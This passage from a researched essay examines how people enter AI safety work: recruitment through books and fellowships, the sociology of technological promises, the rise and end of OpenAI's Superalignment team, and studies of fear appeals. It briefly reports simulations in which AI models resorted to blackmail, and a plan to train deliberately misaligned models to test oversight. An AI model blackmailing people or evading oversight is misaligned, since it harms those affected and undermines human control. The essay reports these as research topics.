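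Yudkowsky published his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* online in instalments from 2010 to 2015. It has far more room to absorb a reader than a fable of a page or two. Harry is raised with a scientist as his stepfather, runs experiments on magic and regards death as a problem to solve. The book contains very little about AI, although the inscription on a magic mirror, read backwards, spells out "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's vision for a benevolent AI.

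The novel's main lesson about duty is what Harry calls heroic responsibility. A pupil who reports a danger to a teacher has followed the rules, but Harry holds that if the teacher then fails, the outcome is still the pupil's fault. Someone who accepts this can't leave the work to others. It is also a demanding way to live and could wear a person out.

Yudkowsky also made his readers partly responsible for how the story ended. Near the end of the novel, he left Harry facing almost certain death and gave readers 60 hours to find a way out, warning that the book would otherwise have a shorter and sadder ending. They succeeded. Green and Appel describe how some people stay involved with a story after finishing it by imagining other endings, writing fan fiction or joining a community of fans. Yudkowsky's novel is itself fan fiction, and its readers could discuss it on LessWrong, which also carried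 the arguments about AI.

Some people in the field describe themselves as though they had a part in such a story. Dony Christie, who organised the picnic in San Francisco, picked a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, hoping their employees might meet there and make a deal. He told Marketplace that his role was "like a night watchman". A watchman only has to wake the others, so his responsibility is more modest than that of Yudkowsky's Harry.

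### What people say brought them in

In interviews in the early 2020s, eleven people working on AI safety described how they had entered the field. All of them knew the effective altruism or rationalist community, and most were active in at least one. Three said that writing by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism, had been particularly important in their decision, and three said the same of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Stephen Casper, for example, moved from biology to statistics and machine learning after reading the book.

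This is weak evidence for the power of stories, because *Superintelligence* is almost entirely argument and the sparrow fable takes up only its opening pages. Of the eleven summaries of people's paths into the field, only Alex Turner's mentions a novel. Others had read essays or moral philosophy. Ondrej Bajgar read a popular article that convinced him AI would be enormously important, but he then studied machine learning without focusing on safety. He began to worry only later, at conferences, when he saw how little attention people paid to long-term effects.

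Turner also gave his own account about a year after he found Yudkowsky's novel, when he had had less time to forget or tidy up the details. He came across the novel by chance and went on to read Yudkowsky's essays, which persuaded him that alignment was a serious problem. *Superintelligence* then convinced him that it was the most important one. He was in the second year of a doctorate and worried that it was too late to learn the mathematics, but he reasoned that not everyone could leave the work to others. He eventually changed his research topic and his supervisor. He seems to have found the arguments through the novel and to have been persuaded mostly by the arguments.

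Turner thought this route too slow to recommend and asked how to win over friends more quickly. The blogger Scott Alexander had already tested several articles about AI risk on his readers, and Turner took the results to mean that the articles worked about equally well. If so, how an author presents the risk may matter less than whether people read about it at all. But people who volunteer to read about AI risk on a blog that often discusses it are unusually receptive.

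Community surveys reach many more people than interviews do. In LessWrong's surveys from the early 2010s, a sizeable minority of respondents said they had found the site through Yudkowsky's novel. In surveys of effective altruists, 80,000 Hours and personal contacts such as friends are regularly among the most common ways people report having found the movement. However, most respondents to these surveys do not work on AI safety, and finding a website is a much smaller step than changing jobs.

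All these accounts can be distorted by memory. A person looking back on several years of reading, conversations and job applications may well credit a book, because a single turning point makes a better story than a gradual change. People also learn from each other how to tell the story of joining. Someone who has heard ten colleagues mention *Superintelligence* will find it easier to remember being influenced by it.

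Accounts from people in the field also leave out those who read the same books and did not enter it. Suppose that 200,000 people read *Superintelligence* and that it led 300 of them into the field. All 300 could truthfully name the book as a cause, but more than 99.8% of its readers would not have been drawn in by it. Nobody can tell from the 300 alone how they differed from the rest. The 300 may have had more mathematical training, fewer financial obligations or a friend who was already applying.

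The interviews are also getting old, and they cover people who joined when the field was much smaller. Newcomers have used capable chatbots and seen AI incidents in the news, so they may not have needed stories like the sparrow fable or the Harry Potter fan fiction to take the subject seriously.

### How the field passes the story on

Few people change careers after reading a book without any contact with others who have made the same change. In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, examined how the field forms and keeps its members. They treat the field as an epistemic culture, a community with its own ways of producing and judging knowledge. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community".

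They described and analysed the community's practices at four "sites": online community-building (web forums and career advice), forecasting, research, and prize competitions. This method can show which channels exist and what people do there, but not how many people entered the field through each one or what they would have done otherwise.

Ahmed and colleagues begin their study by imagining a computer science student who wants to be ethical. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers. Casper's actual path began in a similar way. He joined his university's effective altruism club, read the same book and changed what he studied.

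On forums, newcomers can read years of argument, ask questions and begin to write, often before they have any qualifications. Career advisers turn a general worry into practical questions about which degree or internship to choose. Forecasters attach dates to the story, and the scenario "AI 2027" does so month by month. Safety papers show newcomers problems they could start on now. Researchers post these papers on the forums, so outsiders can follow the work.

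Prizes pay people to think about long-term AI risk in the field's own terms. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for work that would substantially change its views about AI. Critics could win as well as believers, so the competition did more than spread a message, but even critics had to learn the fund's assumptions in detail to argue against them.

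Medicine and physics also have student societies, career advisers, journals and prizes, so the existence of these channels does not show that the ideas they spread are wrong. The more serious concern is that people who meet a claim at all four sites may think four independent sources have confirmed it, when the same small group is behind them all. Ahmed and colleagues are right that outsiders need to understand this culture to judge its claims, but outsiders still have to examine the claims themselves.

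The channels also affect which role people think they should take. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, outlets such as 80,000 Hours mostly present researchers as role models, and rationalists admire "wizard power", such as original research, more than the "king power" of recruiting and directing large numbers of researchers. Scronkfinkle and Yudkowsky's Harry fit this preference well, because both are clever individuals who see what others have missed.

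Recruiting can become an aim in itself. People often reason that they can achieve more by bringing in two others like themselves than by working alone, which *Now what* compares to a pyramid scheme. If everybody reasoned this way, nobody would be left to do the research.

### Friends, jobs and grants

At least seven of the eleven people interviewed had taken part in an internship, fellowship or workshop on AI safety or existential risk, more than twice as many as named any one book. People usually apply to these programmes because of something they have already read, so this doesn't mean that the programmes mattered more. Ramana Kumar began reading LessWrong when it was new, which is probably why he later attended a MIRI workshop during a doctorate in another area of computer science. He met collaborators there, and one of the projects that followed won a grant. Google DeepMind, which was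 setting up a safety team at about that time and already knew of him, then hired him. He might have remained a reader if he hadn't gone to the workshop.

John Wentworth's path shows that a story may do little by itself to recruit someone. He knew about AI safety as a student but did not make it a priority, and spent the next five years as a data scientist. In those years he became interested in the nature of agency for its own sake. He left his job in 2018, the year MIRI researchers published work on agency that resembled his own, and then attended a MIRI fellowship and won a grant. Between learning about the danger and entering the field, he had gained a research question he liked, people who shared it and money to work on it.

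Money alone cannot explain why Matthew Khoriaty chose a safety fellowship over Amazon, but the fellowship paid around $65,000, and he could hardly have made the same choice if nobody had funded it. The field did not depend on any single funder. The Future Fund closed in late 2022 when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt, yet the field still more than doubled in size by 2025, according to estimates. Other funders remained, and AI was becoming much harder to ignore.

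The influence of friends is the hardest to separate from that of stories, because friends recommend books and people make new friends through books. The sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi, suggests a way to separate them. He compared volunteers who went to Mississippi with accepted applicants who stayed at home. The two groups held similar views about the cause, but those who went had closer ties to other volunteers. AI safety fellowships could make the same comparison by asking everyone they accept, including those who decline, what they had read and whom they knew before they applied.

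## How visions of the future attract resources and coordinate work

The fellowships and grants that helped bring people like Khoriaty and Wentworth into AI safety existed because funders had already accepted a claim about the future. Sociologists have studied how such claims turn into budgets, jobs and deadlines, mostly in fields other than AI. They call this research the sociology of expectations, and its main idea is that promising a technology can help bring it about.

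### From a promise to a requirement

*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993), a thesis that includes the worldwide race to develop high-definition television, is an early statement of the idea. Its central claim is that people convert promises into requirements. Someone makes a loose promise, for example that television pictures will become as sharp as cinema. If enough engineers, officials and investors accept it, they start to work out what keeping it would require, such as a new kind of screen or a broadcasting standard. These requirements justify a budget, which pays for staff. The staff report their progress, the funders decide whether to strengthen, weaken or drop the promise, and the cycle starts again.

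Once organizations have committed resources to a shared vision, it is hard for them to abandon it. In 1986 European governments and companies began developing their own analogue standard for high-definition television, partly because they feared that Japan would otherwise set the world standard. They continued until 1993, even after American engineers had shown that digital television was feasible.

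Promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when it needs continued investment but nobody can yet show that it is useful. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, give the example of clinical biotechnology and note that failed expectations have sometimes badly damaged the credibility of whole professions and institutions. Promises also coordinate people who never meet. Joly and Le Renard (2021) write about genetics and nuclear energy, and describe how a promised technology comes to look necessary, which leads many people to plan for the same future. For example, a university might open a degree course because it expects companies to hire, while the companies expand because they expect there to be graduates.

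Some futures are easier to picture than others, which affects who gets funding. In the 1980s, industrial robots dominated public discussion of automation. Programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery, got little attention although they arguably mattered more.

*Democracy versus innovation* (Pesch, 2019), a blog post, describes how promoters of a failed technology blame a lack of money, too much legislation or an unready society, while nobody examines whether their promise was credible. Pesch offers this as an observation rather than a measured result. Blaming a lack of money is convenient for promoters because almost any failed project could have had more funding.

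Warnings can start the same cycle. If a funder accepts that superintelligence may arrive by a certain date, somebody needs to know how to control it by then, and researchers can ask for money to find out. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) treats promises as part of research rather than just an aid to it, and asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media.

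Most of the evidence for the cycle comes from case studies, which tend to cover promises that attracted attention. Ignored promises leave few records. The cycle therefore describes well how successful promises work, but it can't be used to estimate how often promises succeed. Investors may also back a promise because they have good independent reasons to believe it, in which case the promise had less effect than it seems.

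### Visions from the heads of AI companies

Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim first developed the idea of sociotechnical imaginaries by studying countries, including South Korea and its plans for nuclear energy, whereas Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for them in manifestos. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner uses the term "vanguard vision" for the vision of a smaller group close to the frontier of a technology, whose members claim the authority to interpret what the technology will mean for everyone else. Such a vision becomes an imaginary only if a much wider public takes it up.

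Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, analysed two such visions, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published within weeks of each other in 2024. Altman's "The Intelligence Age" runs to about 1,000 words and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" to about 10,000. Barkett found the same four rhetorical moves in both:

- **Self-exemption:** the author distances himself from hype and then engages in it. Amodei dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, but goes on to predict the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
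- **Inevitability:** AI appears as the next step in history. Altman moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, as though nobody had decided to build it.
- **Qualified acknowledgement:** the author admits a risk and remains as optimistic as before.
- **Implicit indispensability:** the author's company seems necessary to the good future, although he hardly mentions it. Amodei names Anthropic only twice.

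The two companies compete and have different attitudes to risk, so Barkett would have expected their leaders' visions to differ more if they were only public relations. He concludes that something about running a leading AI company pushes people towards this kind of vision, though he accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may also contribute.

Two essays are not much evidence for a conclusion about companies in general. Barkett has no data on how readers responded, and no comparison with a similar company whose leader wrote differently. Some of his evidence would also support his argument if it were the opposite. If Amodei had mentioned Anthropic on every page, a critic could have called it self-promotion, but Barkett treats Amodei's near silence about the company as a subtler form of the same thing.

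Barkett proposes a fair test for distinguishing self-exemption from ordinary hedging, which is whether an author's caution affects the rest of the essay, for example by narrowing the claims that follow. He thinks Amodei's caution fails the test, though he does not accuse him of bad faith. That judgment is debatable, because Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of physical experiments, and settles on 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, although he is open to 1,000. He also called for slower AI development in September 2026, so his position evidently did not stop him from imagining a different pace.

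*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) links money for AGI to "deep hype", which lasts much longer than the ordinary hype that fades once a product arrives and people can judge it. Promoters of deep hype promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise in the present. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype. Four are about what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five are about its effects on governance, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

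According to Belsunces Gonçalves, this uncertainty suits venture capitalists, who make money by betting on technologies that do not exist yet. A vague idea of AGI allows investors with different hopes to back the same company. He points to OpenAI's April 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion, which he describes as the largest ever for a private technology start-up. He also thinks that warnings of extinction help sustain the hype, since they too make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable.

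This is a theoretical paper built on quotations, and Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for choosing them, so readers cannot tell whether he left out statements that don't fit his theory well. He also gets an important sequence wrong, placing the Future of Life Institute's open letter six days after Altman's May 2023 testimony to the US Senate, when it came out almost two months before. One of his main examples of investment is a $10 billion partnership with Microsoft, which is not a venture capital firm.

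His point about definitions is good, and Benaich's undefined "AGI 2027" is a fair example of the problem. But people can check more of the promises than he allows. Amodei, for instance, said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Todd found that company leaders overestimated recent progress only slightly. If AGI were mainly a product of hype, their errors would probably be much larger.

### The rise and end of Superalignment

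OpenAI's Superalignment team went through most of the cycle in less than a year. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, with its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike as leaders. They thought that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and that nobody knew how to control it. They promised to solve the core technical problems within four years but admitted that they might fail.

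The team then turned the promise into requirements. Because people would not be able to supervise systems much more intelligent than themselves, the team planned first to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which could do much of the remaining work. For this they needed ways to use AI to help judge the work of other AI systems and to check what a trained model had learned. They also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their checks would detect them.

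OpenAI then pledged the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. Sutskever made the project his main research focus, the team recruited machine learning researchers, and in December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside work on the same problems.

That month the team published its first major result, on whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger system, as people would have to do with a superintelligence. The researchers had a model at about the level of GPT-2 label the answers to various tasks, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, and with an added technique it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. The experiment did not solve the problem of supervising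 a superintelligence, but it gave other researchers a version of the problem that they could already measure and try to improve on.

In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received the promised 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

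The pledge had no public schedule, so OpenAI could have left most of it until the last year without clearly breaking its word. The 20% was also a share of the computing power the company had in July 2023. If that computing power had since grown fivefold, for example, the pledge would have come to only 4% of the new total.

Leike's complaint resembles the excuse that Pesch describes, but it is better supported than usual because the company made a specific pledge that several people said it broke. This doesn't show whether the plan would have worked with all the promised computing power. Lack of resources also may not have been the only reason the team ended. In November 2023, Sutskever had voted with OpenAI's board to remove Altman, who returned within days, and this is unlikely to have helped the team.

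Work on the agenda continued after the team ended. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead a group working on automated alignment research and on training strong systems with weak supervisors, and several former colleagues followed him. In June, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within three months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed from the team in April, published "Situational Awareness" in June and later started an investment fund. The researchers could pursue their vision elsewhere, but OpenAI owned the computing power, and nobody outside the company could enforce its pledge.

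### Four pictures of success

Superalignment was based on a particular picture of success, in which AI systems help people solve the hardest problems. Byrnes (2024) compares this picture with three others in *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, and warns that all four descriptions are caricatures. Transformative AI here means roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

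| Vision | What success looks like | Work that would help | A main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper AIs | AIs do what their human supervisors want | Interpretability (studying what happens inside AI models), better supervision, tests of dangerous abilities | Somebody else builds an autonomous AI that seeks power |
| Autonomous AIs | AIs do what they think best, and this turns out well | Research on human social instincts, copying human brains in software | Everything depends on the AIs having good values |
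| Enhanced human brains | People become much more intelligent, perhaps by merging with AI | Brain-computer interfaces, genetics, neuroscience | Enhancement comes too late or achieves too little |
| No transformative AI | Nobody builds it, either yet or ever | Campaigning, legislation, tracking of chips | A delay still leaves people needing a plan |

People who share a vision of the future can coordinate without sharing a boss or even talking. A researcher who studies the inner workings of language models and an official who drafts rules for testing them may never meet, but their work fits together if both expect a few large companies to run AIs under human supervision. A shared vision also helps people decide what to leave out. For example, a map of the connections in a human brain is essential for copying a brain in software but only slightly useful for connecting a living brain to a computer.

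Byrnes's impression, which is not based on a survey, is that the helper vision is the most common one at companies that develop language models and among machine learning safety researchers. Many of them see helper AIs as a stepping stone, as the Superalignment team did, and would leave later decisions to people with better tools. Byrnes worries that the people making those decisions might be only slightly more capable than today's researchers and have less time. For this reason, and because he thinks a future with autonomous AIs will probably happen anyway, he wants more technical work on such AIs. He has mixed feelings about that future and thinks most people would not want it.

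People can work toward the same vague vision while expecting different things from it. Byrnes has noticed that the same people imagine helper AIs under very close supervision when asked whether the AIs would be safe, and working at superhuman speed when asked whether they could compete. These two pictures may be incompatible. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that AI would have to automate at least 97% of research tasks to speed up research thirtyfold, because people working at their old speed would take too long to do more than about 3% of the work. The commenter concluded that some helper AIs might work for the equivalent of many months without talking to anyone, while people monitored perhaps 1% of what they did.

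Byrnes replied that he was more concerned with who decides the goal. An AI that invents a better solar cell because somebody asked for one is close to the helper vision, even if it rents the laboratory and orders the parts itself. An AI that talks its religious creators out of their faith is much closer to the autonomous vision, even if all it does is chat. Two people could both say they were working towards helper AIs and disagree completely about how much an AI should do on its own.

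### One vision or several

People who want a clearer direction for the field may mean one of three things. Strategic clarity is a well-grounded account of the problem, the available options and how some of them could lead to success. Strategic consensus means that nearly everyone in the field accepts the same account. Strategic coherence is more modest and means that different groups avoid wrecking each other's work. A field could have clarity without consensus if the supporters of each vision had worked out their own plan in detail.

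One argument for consensus is that the field is small. It had around 1,100 full-time staff by the 2025 count, and a plan that needs 800 of them can't succeed if they are divided evenly among four plans. Some goals also require experts to ask for the same thing. Governments are unlikely to agree on an international halt to AI development if half of the experts they consult want to build helper AIs as fast as possible.

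The case for pursuing several visions is that nobody knows which assumptions are right. Suppose that each of four plans would have a 20% chance of success if the whole field worked on it, and a 10% chance if the field were divided equally among them. If the plans succeeded or failed independently, dividing the field would give a 34% chance that at least one worked, which is better than the 20% chance from backing a single plan. This advantage disappears if all four plans would fail for the same reason, such as superintelligence arriving before any of them was ready. It also depends on a quarter of the field being enough to carry out a plan.

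Coherence looks more achievable than consensus, and it is probably the better aim because nobody knows much about which plan will work. But it is hard to achieve between people who want to build advanced AI safely and people who want nobody to build it. A company that develops more capable systems to study their safety may speed up the development that campaigners are trying to delay. Some people who want a delay could also undermine their own cause. Byrnes suspects that many popular proposals for slowing AI down would speed it up.

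### Ten people, five needed

A vision can also affect whether people join by changing what they expect others to do. A small game illustrates how this might work. Ten people can each choose to join a project that succeeds if at least five of them do, and everyone benefits from success whether or not they joined. Joining takes effort, and each person values success ten times as much as avoiding that effort.

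Each of the ten can change the outcome only if exactly four of the other nine join, since the project then succeeds with her and fails without her. If she thinks that each of the others will join with probability *q*, independently of the rest, the probability that she is decisive is 126 × *q*⁴ × (1 − *q*)⁵, where 126 is the number of ways to pick four people out of nine. Because the benefit is ten times the cost, joining is worth it for her only if this probability is above 10%.

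With these payoffs, she should join only if *q* is between roughly 0.23 and 0.67. At *q* = 0.2, she has only a 6.6% chance of being decisive, because the project will probably fail whatever she does, so she stays out. At *q* = 0.5, the chance rises to 24.6% and she joins. At *q* = 0.9, it falls to 0.08%, because the others will almost certainly succeed without her, and she stays out again. An organiser can therefore recruit her by raising her confidence in the others from 0.2 to 0.5, but would lose her by raising it further to 0.9.

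The result is quite different if only those who join can benefit, which economists call an assurance game. For example, a shared safety standard might help only the companies that use it, and only once enough of them have adopted it. A person who joins now benefits whenever at least four of the other nine also join, even if her own choice doesn't decide the outcome.

| Chance that each of the others joins (*q*) | Exactly four others join | At least four others join |
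|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.6% | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 74.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.08% | 99.99% |

She still stays out at *q* = 0.2, because 8.6% is below the 10% she needs, but she joins in the other two cases. More confidence in the others always makes joining more attractive, and an organiser has no reason to worry about sounding too optimistic.

AI safety has features of both games. Protection from extinction would reach everyone, as in the first game. Interesting colleagues, a salary and a good reputation go mainly to people who take part, as in the assurance game, and may well become easier to get as the field grows. More confidence could therefore attract people who want a career in a growing field and put off people who want to work only where they are needed.

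Both games leave out a great deal. People differ in what they can contribute, nobody knows how many are needed, and success can be partial. People can also talk and wait to see who joins before deciding. Some will join out of duty even when they expect to make no difference, as Benford's disarmament activists did, and others would enjoy the work anyway. Someone who cares about the benefit to everyone, not only to herself, would join at much lower odds. In both games, every contribution helps, whereas people in AI safety argue about whether some of the work does harm.

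The games also don't explain where people get their estimates of *q*, which in practice come partly from announcements and news. A researcher who heard in July 2023 that OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to alignment might have decided that others were handling the problem, then decided ten months later, after reading Leike's resignation posts, that it was hopeless.

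## Whether fear or hope moves people to act

A researcher who gave up on alignment after reading Leike's posts would still have believed in the danger but lost her sense of efficacy, the belief that her own or her group's actions can make a difference. Many psychologists who study frightening messages think that fear moves people to act mainly when they also have this belief. Nearly all of their evidence comes from health campaigns, which usually recommend an action such as getting a vaccine or giving up smoking.

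### How people respond to a frightening message

In 1953, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students lectures on tooth decay, some much more frightening than others. The mildest lecture changed the students' reported dental habits the most. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach identified three defensive reactions. Anxious people may avoid thinking about the topic, turn against the speaker, or either forget the message or decide that the threat is minor.

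Kim Witte's 1992 extended parallel process model tries to explain why some frightened people react like this while others do something about the danger. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages about heavy drinking, describes it as one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals. Witte built the model from earlier theories and, according to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, brought the emotion of fear back into them.

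In Witte's model, a person first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems minor or remote, she ignores it. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and judges her efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether she could carry it out. When she is confident of both, she tries to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Otherwise she tries to control her fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or getting angry with whoever raised it.

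The threat of human extinction could hardly be more severe, but warnings about it usually give ordinary readers little sense of efficacy. They can't retrain a language model or close a data centre, and experts disagree about whether any of the technical plans would work. If Witte is right, the same book could lead a machine learning researcher to join a safety fellowship and her neighbour to avoid the topic. Benford's disarmament activists had this problem too, and got round it by appealing to duty, which Witte's model doesn't include.

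### What the health evidence supports

In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published "Appealing to Fear", a meta-analysis of 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. They compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The frightening messages raised a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. At that effect size, about 61% of the people who received them would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

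The effect was larger when a message included a statement about efficacy, as Witte's model predicts. But messages without one generally helped too, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. These findings count against the model's prediction of avoidance.

In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had concluded instead that threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. They included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. Few experiments met these conditions, so their result is less precise, but it bears more directly on what makes people act. Researchers and institutions still disagree about this. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

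Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what readers already know. Most parents know that measles vaccines exist and where to get one, so they feel able to protect their children even if a leaflet about measles doesn't mention vaccines. Few people who read about superintelligence know of anything comparable they could do, so leaving out the remedy is probably riskier in a warning about AI.

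*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. In it, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many got vaccinated.

Appealing to fear appears to have backfired at least once. *Misinformation lingers in memory* recounts that parents became more likely to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism after Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed them pictures of sick children. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* warns that defensive reactions may be most common among the people who most need to change their behaviour. In AI, these might be the developers of the most powerful systems, who would have to give up the most.

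Fear appeals also seem to work better for something people do once than for something they must keep doing. Tannenbaum and colleagues found this difference, and *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites it as a reason to expect fear appeals to work for vaccination. By the same reasoning, a frightening article might get someone to sign a petition or call a senator, but it is less likely to keep them in a research job for ten years.

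### The appeal to loss aversion

People who want to lead with the danger sometimes cite loss aversion. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in their 1979 prospect theory that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. On this view, describing what humanity could lose should motivate people more than describing what it could gain.

But whether something counts as a loss depends on what people take for granted. Someone who expects to die of cancer may see a cure as a gain. Once she expects AI to cure her, she may see a pause in AI development as a loss. A person who wants faster AI can therefore appeal to loss aversion just as easily.

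Kahneman and Tversky also asked people to choose between losses. In one question, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. A pause in AI development would bring fairly certain losses, such as delayed medicines and lower profits, in return for a smaller chance of catastrophe. Someone who sees the choice this way might prefer to gamble on continuing development.

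Most people were cautious about very unlikely losses, and 83% chose to lose 5 for certain rather than face a one in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. These answers probably do not carry over directly to AI, because Kahneman and Tversky asked about hypothetical sums of money with exact odds, and nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe. If they did carry over directly, people would be keener to take precautions against a 0.1% risk than an 80% one.

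Direct tests of messages give little support to loss aversion. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis by Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease were more persuasive than messages about the disadvantages of failing to. O'Keefe and Jensen found that the difference was tiny, equivalent to a correlation of 0.03, and came mostly from messages about dental hygiene. Messages about losses also aren't necessarily frightening; telling dental patients that they will miss out on fresh breath, for example, probably won't scare them.

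### Sharing, believing and planting trees

The largest experiment on motivating messages about a global, long-term threat concerns climate change. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each participant to one intervention or to a control group that read a literary passage. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs, support for climate policies and whether they would share climate information on social media.

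Participants could also get real trees planted by doing a dull task. They could search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 points higher |
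| Support for climate policy (0–100) | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | 2.6 points higher |
| Willingness to share information | Arousing negative emotions | 12.1% more sharing |
| Pages completed to plant trees (0–8) | None | No improvement, and four interventions reduced it |

Arousing negative emotions increased sharing the most, but it was also one of the four interventions that reduced tree planting, which took more effort. The other three were making climate change feel closer, having people write to a future generation and appealing to people to work together. A campaigner who counted only shares would therefore have chosen an intervention that reduced tree planting.

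Tiredness may explain part of the drop. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people who have spent ten minutes on a survey may not want to spend another ten looking at numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took, some of the negative effects remained, but five other interventions now appeared to increase tree planting, including one that only told people about the scientific consensus. The adjustment was exploratory, so its results need testing in another experiment before anyone relies on them.

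The gains in belief may also have been small because average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. People who work on AI safety presumably have even less room to become more convinced of the danger. The tree-planting result therefore matters most for them, although picking out numbers for a few minutes is a very poor proxy for pursuing a career.

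A later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), found that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint did not motivate them to change their behaviour. Environmental organisations had widely promoted carbon footprint calculators for years without much evidence that they worked, and people in AI safety could easily make the same mistake with a favourite essay or video.

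### What one reading about AI does

Three recent studies tested how people's views of AI change after they read or hear about its dangers. In the first, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects opinions, and found little immediate effect. To check that one reading could change opinions at all, they gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet containing extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Hinton's warnings and an Anthropic report on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations.

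On five-point scales, the 97 readers of the warnings who passed a comprehension test lowered their average rating of AI's effect on society from 2.25 to 1.85, and their average confidence in safety testing from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. However, participants who read neutral explanations of AI became slightly more positive on both questions, so the gap between the two groups was about half a point. This makes it more likely that the warnings caused the change.

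Agreement that humans might lose control of AI did not clearly change in the Doomsday group. This may be because Hou and colleagues used different questions before and after the reading. Readers first considered mild statements, such as that people might rely too much on AI, and later considered whether humans might be unable to turn it off. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among those who had read the warnings, by 0.14 points compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups. The warnings may therefore have made people more afraid of losing control, and the change in questions may have hidden the effect.

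Readers became more worried and less confident in safety testing, one of the main remedies. In Witte's model, people in that position are more likely to avoid the subject than to help, which is a problem for anyone who wants to recruit people with such material.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked their own questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them could be matched across the two surveys.

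Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The change depended heavily on how much they already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
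|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

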